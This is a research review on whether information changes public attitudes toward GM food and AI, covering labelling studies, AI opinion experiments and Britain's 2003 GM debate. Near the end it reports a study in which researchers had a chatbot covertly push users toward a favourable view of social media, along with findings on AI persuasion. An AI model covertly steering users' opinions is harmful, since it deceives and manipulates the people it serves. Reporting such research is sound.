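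Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used surveys of 7,871 people to compare Vermont with the rest of the country. People in Vermont rated how strongly they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, while people in the national survey rated how concerned they were that GM food was a health hazard. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more opposition or concern.

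| Survey | Vermont (opposition) | Rest of the United States (concern) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Because the two surveys asked different questions, Kolodinsky and Lusk compared changes instead of levels. The average in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 afterwards, while the average elsewhere rose from 3.23 to 3.27, so the gap shrank by 0.28 points. Using this method, called difference-in-differences, they attributed the 0.28 to the labels by assuming that the two averages would otherwise have moved in parallel.

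The most quoted result, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a different calculation. Opposition in Vermont was rising in the three surveys before the labels. Kolodinsky and Lusk estimated what opposition would have been if each place had continued on its own trend, and found that the labels lowered opposition by 0.59 points. They got 19% by dividing this by 3.08, the predicted level after the labels. Dividing by 3.67, the predicted level without labels, gives 16%, and the simpler comparison gives about 7%.

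Three surveys are weak evidence of a trend. Opposition in Vermont was unusually high in March 2016, and by March 2017 it was almost exactly where it had been in 2014. The labels may have lowered it, or it may have risen temporarily before the law took effect and then returned to normal. Either way, opposition was no higher after the labels than before, so the data don't support the fear that labels would frighten people.

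Kolodinsky and Lusk asked Vermonters whether they had looked for or noticed information about genetic engineering, and the share who had was about the same before and after the labels appeared. Public education is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in opposition. But people did learn from the labels which foods contained GM ingredients, and some probably discovered that they had been eating GM food for years without noticing any harm. The deficit model is about knowledge of the science, so it leaves out what shoppers learn about their own food.

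Labels may also have given people more control. Shoppers can avoid GM food once it is labelled, and may mind the technology less because of that. Or they may trust manufacturers more for disclosing the ingredients. Lusk suggested to Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that shoppers saw the labels on brands they already trusted and decided that GM ingredients must be acceptable. Kolodinsky and Lusk say they cannot tell from their study which explanation is right. Researchers could separate control from transparency by comparing shops where every brand of a product contains GM ingredients with shops that also stock a brand without them. If labels reduced opposition only in the second group, control would be the more likely explanation.

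### Opponents who say the consequences don't matter

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed a sample that matched the US population on gender, age and income about genetically modifying plants and animals. They found that 64% were opposed. Of those, 71% (45% of the whole sample) were absolute opponents, meaning they agreed with a ban however large the benefits and however small the risks.

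If these answers are literally true, no safety study can persuade nearly half of Americans. But the question did not ask about evidence, and a respondent could agree with the statement and still change their mind about whether GM food is natural or who profits from it. They may also not believe the situation the question describes. If they think companies always exaggerate benefits and hide risks, being told to imagine great benefits and minor risks sounds like an advertisement, and agreeing to a ban is a way of rejecting it. *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence* (2016) disputes the stronger conclusion that opponents don’t care about evidence.

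In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the data that Scott and colleagues had used to link absolute opposition to disgust. They calculated that perceived harm explained 30 times more of the variation in absolute opponents' moral judgments than disgust did. Even people who said the consequences were irrelevant judged GM food more harshly if they thought it more harmful. Gray and Schein dismissed the finding of absolute opposition as "empty absolutism", partly because it depended on hypothetical questions. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* also argues that people oppose GM food because they consider it unsafe and of doubtful value, which would leave more room for information to change their minds.

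A link between harm and moral judgment doesn't show which came first, though. People may condemn GM food because they think it dangerous, or they may think it dangerous because they already condemn it, as cultural cognition would predict. Good evidence of safety should reduce the condemnation if the belief in danger came first, but if the condemnation came first, people would find another danger.

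The basic answers have held up in newer surveys. For *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025), Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in national samples from the United States, France and Germany. Among opponents, 93% in France and 87% in Germany said they would prohibit genetically engineered food whatever the risks and benefits. Surveys reliably get this kind of answer, but that doesn't show people would stick to it if they had a useful GM product in front of them.

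*In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019) describes an experiment that compared arguments about safety with arguments that answered moral objections, such as the charge that scientists are playing God. The paper concluded that opposition responded specifically to the moral arguments. Opponents who say they will never change their minds may therefore be open to persuasion by someone who answers their actual objection.

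A moral objection may contain a factual mistake. *The Deficit Model and the Forgotten Moral Values* points out that calling GM crops unnatural combines a belief about how the crops differ from others with a belief that the difference matters morally. A biology lesson would correct someone who thinks that only modified tomatoes contain genes, but it would not address the objection of someone who has the facts right and opposes moving genes between species that could never breed.

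### From one message to a public argument

An information campaign would lack much of what made the lessons work, although McPhetres and colleagues suggest them as a model for such campaigns. The students had course credit as a reason to attend, and even so 23% did not complete the fifth week. Their teachers had no stake in the outcome, and during the sessions no farmer, campaigner or seed company tried to convince them.

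The nanotechnology experiment also measured the short-run effect of one message, without any debate about it. Braman and colleagues gave all their readers both paragraphs. They expected larger divisions outside the study, where people choose what to read and tend to choose sources that share their outlook.

The Vermont study covered real shops over several months, but it too did not measure how people respond to labels after a public campaign. Vermont's legislators passed the labelling law without a ballot, so supporters and opponents did not run rival advertising campaigns. In a state where voters had to decide, people would have seen the same labels after months of being told that the labels were a warning, or that the industry had something to hide.

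## Experiments that informed people about AI

In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University hired American workers on an online job platform and built an experiment into the job. They tested whether people change their minds about government use of AI after dealing with an algorithm themselves or after reading about what AI might do. Only the reading had an effect, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

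### Working for an algorithm

Margalit and Raviv first paid the workers to fill in a survey on social issues. Among unrelated questions, they asked whether the workers would support having an algorithm, instead of a person, make government decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should get food stamps. Most workers disliked the idea, especially when the decision could punish someone.

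The researchers then described two follow-up jobs, one that paid $1 and one that paid $3 and supposedly suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. Three days later, each worker learned which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a staff member had decided. Margalit and Raviv varied both the job and the decision-maker at random. The two jobs were in fact identical, so the researchers could compare how well people did them.

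Workers who got their assignment from an algorithm were less satisfied with it and put less effort into the job. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". Four to seven days after the job, 1,502 workers completed another survey, which seemed to come from a different employer. Workers managed by an algorithm were no more or less supportive of government algorithms than those managed by a person, and it made no difference whether they had got the job they wanted.

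This is evidence against the common idea that people will accept AI once they are used to it, though a single short job is a weak test. A worker may see no connection between a $1 task and a parole hearing. She may also judge parole algorithms by what they would do to prisoners, not by her own experience with an algorithm on the job. Margalit and Raviv considered both explanations but could not tell which was right.

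Trying out a chatbot had more effect. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, randomly assigned some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain to use generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about the technology and no more worried about their own jobs, but also more supportive of progressive social policy. The study took place in mid-2023, when few workplaces had adopted these tools. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that people may see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more widely.

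### Comments from experts

Margalit and Raviv's workers read eight comments by experts and rated how positive each one was. Some read mostly positive comments about AI, some read mostly negative ones, and the rest read comments about fashion. One positive comment suggested that AI might judge more consistently than people, who get tired and emotional. A negative one warned that a system with no data on race can still discriminate, because it considers factors correlated with race, such as living in a poor neighbourhood.

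Days later, workers who had read the positive comments scored 0.043 to 0.045 points higher on an index of support for government algorithms than workers who had read about fashion. The index probably runs from 0 to 1, which would make the shift about 4% of that range. The margins of error are far too small for the index to be in standard deviations. Being managed by an algorithm moved the same index by at most 0.010, which could be due to chance.

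The effect depended heavily on the decision. Support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher after positive comments and 8 points lower after negative ones. These shifts were among the largest. The comments had little effect on views about parole and restraining orders. Workers already opposed AI most strongly for decisions like these, and the comments seem to have had the most effect where people had no firm view.

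Workers who began with below-average support also became more favourable after reading positive comments, with no significant difference between them and the others. Workers who began as supporters became less favourable after reading negative comments. Motivated reasoning, which Druckman and Bolsen found in opinions about GM food and nanotubes, would have led both groups to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

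The comments made claims about AI's consequences rather than explaining how it works, and some persuaded far more people than others. When asked which positive comment had convinced them most, 26% of workers chose one about accuracy, 21% chose one about safety at work, and 7% chose the one about tired and emotional humans. The workers were also unusually attentive readers, because they were paid to assess each comment and then had to explain which was the most persuasive.

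### What a balanced statement did

Most people don't know how a chatbot works, and many have the wrong idea. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. It asked whether language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by following a fixed set of rules, or by replicating the human brain. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, despite a cash reward for getting it right, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

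If the deficit model is right, people this poorly informed should calm down once they hear both sides. Battiston and colleagues tested something close to this. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read one of three statements by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain, listed possible gains and losses, and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

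Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. If good and bad news had counted equally, we would expect the balanced statement to raise it by about 2 points, roughly halfway between the other two effects. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the increase was larger than that, but the balanced statement clearly did not reduce the demand for government action. In the nanotechnology experiment by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, balanced information did not change average opinion.

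People who want politicians to intervene don't necessarily want restrictions. Support for tax credits for innovation rose by 3.6 points among readers of the balanced statement, which included a promise to promote AI. Support for regulation also rose, but only slightly, and by a similar amount after all three statements, including the optimistic one. An official who published balanced information about AI should therefore expect more people to want government action, but can't be sure what kind.

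The statements also affected whether people said they would sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues offered everyone a choice of three real petitions on Change.org: one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Among people who had read no statement, 45% said they would sign one. The share was 3 points lower after the optimistic statement and 3.5 points lower after the balanced one, while the pessimistic statement made no significant difference. Nearly all of the fall after the balanced statement came from fewer people choosing the optimistic petition. Only about 3% of the sample signed anything, so these are mostly effects on what people said they would do.

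As in Margalit and Raviv's experiment, some people's views shifted away from what they already believed. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among people who had been pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. The other two statements raised concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic.

### Explaining how AI works

In *Application or Functionality?*, Said, Wendt and Potinteu (2026) gave 513 people in Germany information about either what AI is used for or how it works. Those who read about uses were more willing to use AI and less averse to it. After the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and knowledge of AI, both kinds of information reduced aversion. This partly supports the deficit model, but a company that wanted more customers would do better to describe its product than to explain neural networks. Tully and colleagues had earlier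 found that people who score higher on AI literacy tests are less keen to use AI, which also suggests that technical knowledge does little to attract users.

Teaching people about AI can raise their literacy without raising their trust. In the experiment in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training, and afterwards reported AI literacy more than half a standard deviation higher than a comparison group of 133. The extra literacy did not visibly protect their trust in AI, which fell from 5.13 to 4.70, compared with a fall from 4.91 to 4.54 in the comparison group. Trust may have fallen in both groups because both had heard about the limitations of AI.

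Some teachers of AI literacy would not regard lower trust as a failure. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports studies in which some participants read a short warning before talking to a chatbot that was trying to change their opinions. The warning gave them some protection against persuasion. A government that pays for literacy training to increase trust may find that a good course teaches people when not to trust AI.

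*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) also found that lack of understanding explained little of people's distrust of AI advances. In March and April 2024, the study asked 1,491 US adults to read short news excerpts on language, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI and half about other science in the same areas. Readers trusted the AI advances less in all three areas, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating.

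Everyone read about some kind of science, so the study did not test whether news about AI raises or lowers trust compared with no news. The pairs were also not well matched. For dating, one group read about romantic chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love, which compares a product with a scientific finding. The medical pair, an AI system for detecting cervical cancer and an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, was better matched and had the smallest gap.

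Nikolova and Angrisani also asked readers how well they understood each advance, how much it could benefit humanity, and whether it made them afraid or excited. They then estimated how much of the gap in trust each answer accounted for. Understanding accounted for about 7% of the gap for language, 1% for medicine and 10% for dating. Fear mattered more for language, excitement for medicine and doubts about the benefits for dating. These are correlations, because the experiment did not randomly assign understanding or emotions, and people rated their own understanding. Still, the results do not suggest that clearer explanations would have closed much of the gap.

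### Energy, jobs and catastrophe

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 US adults. Some read a text on how AI saves energy, for example in buildings, some read one on how much energy it consumes, and some read neither. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The average was about 9 among people who read neither text. The text on savings raised it by about 21 points, and the text on consumption lowered it by 29.

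Opinions about policy moved much less. On another scale from −100 to 100, the negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance. A campaign could therefore change people's beliefs about AI and electricity without much changing the policies they support. The positive text did raise support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, but that text was about this kind of technology.

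The positive text had no effect on people's intention to use AI more, while the negative one lowered it by 9 points. Attributing the information to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference. People who read either text rated their own knowledge of AI and the environment about 4 to 5 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who read nothing, apparently because what they learned made them realise how much they didn't know.

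People who learn about threats to jobs tend to want the government to act. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarises two earlier experiments on automation. Golin and Rauh (2022) found that information about which jobs machines could do increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain. Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found that workers underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs, and changed their training plans once they knew. Battiston and colleagues describe a third experiment, by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos changed support for restrictive measures such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution.

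Campaigners disagree about whether warnings of human extinction distract people from the harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on this question with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. In every case, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

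People who are concerned about AI do not necessarily act on that concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which would best mobilise the public for AI regulation. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential and messages about extinction had the least, in every demographic group. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the researchers openly argue for mobilising people. Campaign groups, as well as governments and companies, are trying to inform the public.

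### Content and quantity

The table compares the main experiments. "Points" are percentage points unless the row gives a scale.

| Study | People | What they got | Outcome | Size of effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and Raviv | 1,502 US online workers | An algorithm or a person as manager | Support for government algorithms | None | 4–7 days later |
| Margalit and Raviv | Same | Mostly positive or mostly negative expert comments | Support for AI in building enforcement | +12 or −8 points | 4–7 days later |
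| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 British adults | A chance to use generative AI | View of the technology | More positive | Same study |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy | Optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement | Wanting politicians to intervene | −2.6, +6.7 or +4.0 points | Same survey; no effect about two months later |
| Said and colleagues | 513 people in Germany | AI's uses or its workings | Intention to use AI | Higher after reading about uses | Same study |
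| *Train Yourself as an LLM* | 274 people | Role-play of how a language model learns | Trust in AI | −0.43, against −0.37 in the comparison group | Same study |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | 1,491 US adults | News of AI or of other science | Trust in the advance | 0.23 to 1.22 standard deviations lower for AI | Same survey |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 US adults | Positive or negative text on AI and the environment | Support for regulating AI companies (−100 to 100) | −4.2 (could be chance) or +5.4 | Same survey |
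| Hoes and Gilardi | Over 10,000 people in the US and Britain | Headlines about catastrophic risk | Concern about present harms | No reduction | Same survey |

Texts that said AI would bring benefits usually increased support for it, and texts that said it would cause harm usually reduced support. These changes had little to do with whether readers understood the technology better. The deficit model is right that people's opinions respond to information, but wrong to assume that the response will be favourable.

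None of these experiments varied the amount of information while keeping its content the same, so they do not show whether more information would work better. McPhetres and colleagues' three weeks of genetics lessons suggest that it might. So does *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested persuasion about politics rather than about AI. British adults changed their opinions 41% to 52% more after a conversation with a chatbot than after reading a single message it had written. But a longer exchange should make warnings about AI more persuasive, as well as reassurances.

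Information sometimes doesn't address what people object to. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, includes a randomised survey experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The results suggest that people judge the other three on their own merits but judge a proposed data centre by their views of the whole AI industry. If so, a leaflet about water consumption and noise would not answer their main objection.

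### How long the effects last

The effects Margalit and Raviv found lasted at least several days. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later, and the statements no longer had a detectable effect on what people wanted from government. With roughly 750 people in each group, chance could produce gaps of nearly five points, so a small effect might have gone unnoticed. The American election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys.

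Studies of how well AI persuades people about other subjects have followed participants for longer, and most of the effect usually disappears. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of conversations with an AI system on attitudes was 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points five to ten months later.

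Repeating the message for a while doesn't seem to stop its effect from fading. For the pilot study in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to tell some of its 4,423 users that social media was good for mental health whenever the subject came up. The other users got a balanced account. After more than a week, the first group was 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than the second. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the difference was 0.03, which could be due to chance.

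Events can move opinion as much as the strongest of these texts did. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share of US adults who opposed a local data centre rose by 12 points to 61%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). Their general views of AI hardly changed over the same four months. A government that ran one information campaign would be competing with news like this every week, and would probably have to keep repeating the campaign.

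### Since AI became a party issue

Most of these experiments took place before Americans began to divide over AI by party. Margalit and Raviv found no significant difference between Democratic and Republican workers in February 2023, and they think this may be why people were so open to new information. Margalit called the opportunity "perhaps only a temporary one". In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues still found that political ideology made no significant difference to how people responded. Legislators had also supported early AI policy across party lines, partly because the parties had not yet told anyone what to think, according to *How new issues become polarized*.

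Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable, according to the Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). Democrats have also become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

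Republicans and Democrats have stayed much closer on whether AI needs rules. In the spring of 2026, about two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, with little difference between the parties (ScienceBlog, *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*). In June, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release (Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). In the local ballots of November 2026, voters in both Republican and Democratic areas rejected or restricted data centres (*Data Center Constructions in the United States*, 2026).

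The findings about regulation are therefore more likely to still hold than the findings about trust. A balanced text would probably still not reduce the demand for government action, because that demand is high in both parties. Reassurance may now do less to build trust, because much of it comes from companies and from an administration that voters judge partly by party. Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger hardly matters, but they compared a scientist with a journalist, neither of whom was speaking for a party or selling a product.

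Some newer trials may show how far opinions have hardened. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment in June 2026 with about 1,500 participants, some of whom would watch a video on how technology replaces workers and others a video on how it makes them more productive. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, planned for August to November, would ask people to think about AI from the standpoint of their economic or another identity, and then to divide $100 between organisations dealing with its different effects.

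## GM crops: what public debate and resistance changed

Public resistance kept most GM crops out of European fields and led to strict labelling rules across the European Union. GM Nation?, the national debate that the British government funded in 2003, had little effect of its own.

### From tomato paste to moratorium

The first GM foods sold in Britain met little opposition. Shops began selling a labelled GM tomato paste in 1996, and some cheesemakers already used an enzyme from GM microbes. According to The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the arrival of soya beans from the United States and Canada was particularly influential in turning opinion. From late 1996 exporters shipped GM and conventional beans mixed together. Soya goes into many processed foods, so shoppers could no longer tell whether they were eating GM soya. In polls collected in Ipsos' *GM Food*, support for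 GM food fell from 31% of British adults in December 1996 to 22% in June 1998, and opposition rose from 50% to 58%.

The government had also lost credibility in March 1996, when ministers admitted, after years of reassurance, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) calls that crisis a turning point in how people saw British science policy. Shoppers who remembered it had some reason to doubt official statements that GM food was safe.

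Supermarkets acted before legislators did. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most of the big chains followed in 1999. The GM tomato paste also disappeared from shops.

The EU authorised no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law imposed a moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. They gave restoring public and market confidence as one reason. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approvals resumed the next year. The order of events and the reason the governments gave at the time are fairly good evidence that resistance changed the law, though no organised public engagement was involved.

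Britain had a separate voluntary agreement between government and industry to hold back commercial planting while the government ran large field trials, according to the environmental news service edie. The government had begun the trials after its conservation adviser, English Nature, warned in 1998 that GM crops bred to survive weedkiller might harm wildlife.

### Britain's national debate

In 2001 an advisory body with members from several sides of the argument recommended a public debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, agreed. She promised a "genuine, balanced discussion" and said the government would listen. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, describe this as a pledge to consider the public's views alongside those of experts. Beckett also commissioned a review of the science and a study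 of costs and benefits.

An independent board that included both supporters and opponents of GM crops oversaw the debate. The government first offered £250,000, which its own advisers called "derisory" (Hagan, *Public debate or PR stunt?*). It later raised the budget to £500,000. The board's contractors held nine workshops to find out which questions mattered to people. Eight were with residents who had taken no part in the controversy.

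The debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003. About 1,000 people came to six regional events. Councils, campaigners and voluntary groups held smaller meetings, and estimates of the total range from 400 to 700. People also returned about 37,000 feedback forms, on paper or online.

The campaign site GMWatch reprinted the board's analysis of the forms in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). In a random sample of 2,045 forms, 54% of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, 18% would accept them only if they could not contaminate other crops, 13% wanted more research first, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances.

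The industry's trade body claimed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, according to an article in GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*. That figure probably came from the board's grouping of respondents by their answers, which classed 47% as implacably opposed to GM and 32% as somewhat opposed. But people can give similar answers without anyone organising them. In a random sample of 200 written comments, the board found only three that repeated the same list of questions.

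The forms were unrepresentative because anyone could send one in, and people who feel strongly are more likely to do so. Just after the debate, the polling company MORI interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,363 people and found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. MORI's question was about food and the form's was about growing crops, so the 36% and the 54% are not strictly comparable. But both groups also responded to similar statements about risks and benefits.

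| Agreed that | Feedback forms | MORI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could mean cheaper food for consumers | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could need fewer pesticides and fertilisers | 14% | 44% |

People who sent in forms were only slightly more likely than others to think the health effects were unknown, but far less likely to see any benefit. The evaluators concluded that the debate had overstated outright opposition but not the breadth of concern, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*. Politicians sometimes missed this distinction. In the House of Commons, for example, the Conservative John Whittingdale said the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed growing GM crops commercially.

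### What happened when people learned more

The board also recruited 77 people who had no significant knowledge of GM crops or involvement in the controversy, and divided them into ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members read the official booklet and anything else they could find, and kept diaries of what they learned.

By the second meeting, participants were more worried about the risks and almost completely uncertain about the long-term effects on health. They were also more convinced that GM technology could bring medical benefits. They didn't want farmers to grow GM crops commercially yet, but preferred a delay to a permanent ban.

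Contrary to the deficit model, the British groups objected more after learning more. The American students objected less after three weeks of genetics lessons, but they all studied the same neutral material. The British groups chose much of their own reading, as an interested person normally would, so they probably met arguments from both sides. However, the groups included only 77 people, and the board had no comparison group that skipped the reading, so news events could explain part of the change.

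The board made this one of its main findings, saying that the more people engage with GM issues, the harder their attitudes become. It also cited the forms, which showed that people with the least fixed views had taken the least part in the debate. But people already committed to opposing GM had more reason to attend meetings. The narrow-but-deep groups are better evidence because the organisers questioned the same people twice.

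The board also presented these groups as a control, to check whether the general public thought differently from the people who had volunteered. Because the groups shared many of the volunteers' worries, the board argued that the volunteers were not an unrepresentative activist minority. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*. A control group does not receive the treatment, but these people had spent two weeks studying GM crops, so their views at the end are weak evidence of what people who had not done so thought.

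According to The Open University, the organisers responded by playing down the claim that the groups had confirmed the volunteers' views. They stressed instead that the groups had shown how opinions develop, and pointed out that group members had more doubts and fewer fixed positions than the volunteers. This retreat was reasonable, because the groups can show how some uninvolved people reacted to learning about GM crops, but the MORI survey is the better guide to what the country thought.

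### What the government did with the answers

The debate came before the decision on commercial growing, but long after companies had developed the crops. Participants also lacked much of the evidence. The government published the study of costs and benefits on 11 July, a week before the debate ended (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 2003). Scientists reported the first field-trial results on 16 October, after the debate had ended (Chassy, Carter and colleagues, 2003, *UK field-scale evaluations answer wrong questions*).

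Residents had more influence over the questions, since the workshops helped set them. They could also answer "no", and most of those who sent in forms did. But the government had not promised to act on that answer, and it had limited power to ban a crop that the EU had approved. Ministers and organisers also judged success differently. In March 2003 the environment minister, Michael Meacher, said the government would judge the debate by whether it helped people understand the issues and reach their own view. The board's tests included whether its report had any impact on the government.

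Beckett replied to the public in the House of Commons on 9 March 2004 (Hansard, 2004). She opposed commercial growing of GM beet and oilseed rape under the conditions used in the trials, and agreed in principle to one type of GM maize. Whittingdale said that a Cabinet committee had settled this nearly a month earlier, and quoted leaked minutes describing the public as "unlikely to be receptive". When MPs asked why the government had held a debate and ignored it, Beckett answered that the debate was never a referendum and was meant to explore the range of public concerns.

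She followed the trials, refusing GM beet and rape and approving GM maize. Fields of GM beet and rape had fewer of the weeds and insects that farmland wildlife depends on than conventional fields, while fields of GM maize had more of them than conventional maize fields. If she had followed the forms, she would have refused all three crops. Critics also argued about the trials, disputing the maize result because the conventional fields had used atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was phasing out. Novotny (2004), in *Decision on Commercial Growing of GM Maize*, found no basis for the approval other than the trials.

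Beckett also announced plans for a code of practice to keep GM and other crops apart, and said the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for farmers whose crops it contaminated. Many people had asked on their forms for protection against contamination. But Beckett's advisers had reported separately on the same subject, and she credited them with the code. Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence "minor", with no clear input into later policy.

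No farmer ever grew the maize commercially. Its owner, Bayer CropScience, abandoned its plans on 31 March 2004, saying that the government's conditions meant another open-ended delay and made the five-year-old variety unprofitable (*Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, Times Higher Education, 2004). The government blamed the market. Beckett did not expect planting before spring 2005, and the EU licence ran out in October 2006, so Bayer could have had at most two harvests.

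Both explanations are probably right. The EU licence and the British conditions left little time to earn money, and retailers had left few buyers. Beckett told MPs that there was "little, if any, demand" for GM produce. A company that expected supermarkets to accept milk and meat from animals fed on its maize might have waited and applied again.

The protesters had a mixed effect on the trials. Some tried to destroy the crops. Beckett pointed out that if they had succeeded, the government would have had no evidence for refusing the beet and the oilseed rape.

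### Resistance as a warning signal

Martin Bauer, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, offered a theory of how resistance can matter even when nobody consults the public. In a 1995 collection of essays on resistance to new technology, he compared resistance to pain, which draws a person's attention to a part of the body, makes her stop and work out what is wrong, and gives her a reason to act differently. In the same way, resistance can show developers where a technology has a problem and push them to change its design, its uses or the rules on it. Developers who put resistance down to ignorance risk leaving the problem in place.

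Europe's experience with GM crops fits this theory in some ways. People objected to GM food much more than to GM medicine, and the technology continued in medicine. By 2004 about a million people depended on insulin from GM organisms, according to Beckett. She told MPs that participants in the debate had seen little benefit to people in the existing crops, and said researchers should turn to crops with a clear benefit. The EU's labelling rules also addressed the complaint about mixed soya.

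Resistance changed where other GM products were sold and used, but not the products themselves. Companies kept selling herbicide-tolerant crops in the Americas, and European farmers kept feeding imported GM soya to their animals. A shopper who avoided GM food in 2004 could still unknowingly buy meat from those animals, because EU rules did not require the meat to be labelled.

Pain can also mislead, since a harmless injury may hurt badly and a serious disease may not hurt at all. A strong protest likewise shows that people object, but not whether they are right about the danger. The government's science review found no verifiable harm to people or animals after seven years of eating GM products. Bauer's theory is hard to test, because almost any later change could count as a response to resistance. It would have stronger support if developers had changed the particular features that people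 complained about.

### Gene-edited plants

Newer tools such as CRISPR can alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which relaxes the rules for some plants edited this way (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

The regulation creates two categories of plants. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional once officials confirm that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the existing GM rules, which require a risk assessment and authorisation before sale. The regulation will apply two years after it enters into force, so no earlier than the summer of 2028. It does not cover farm animals or microorganisms.

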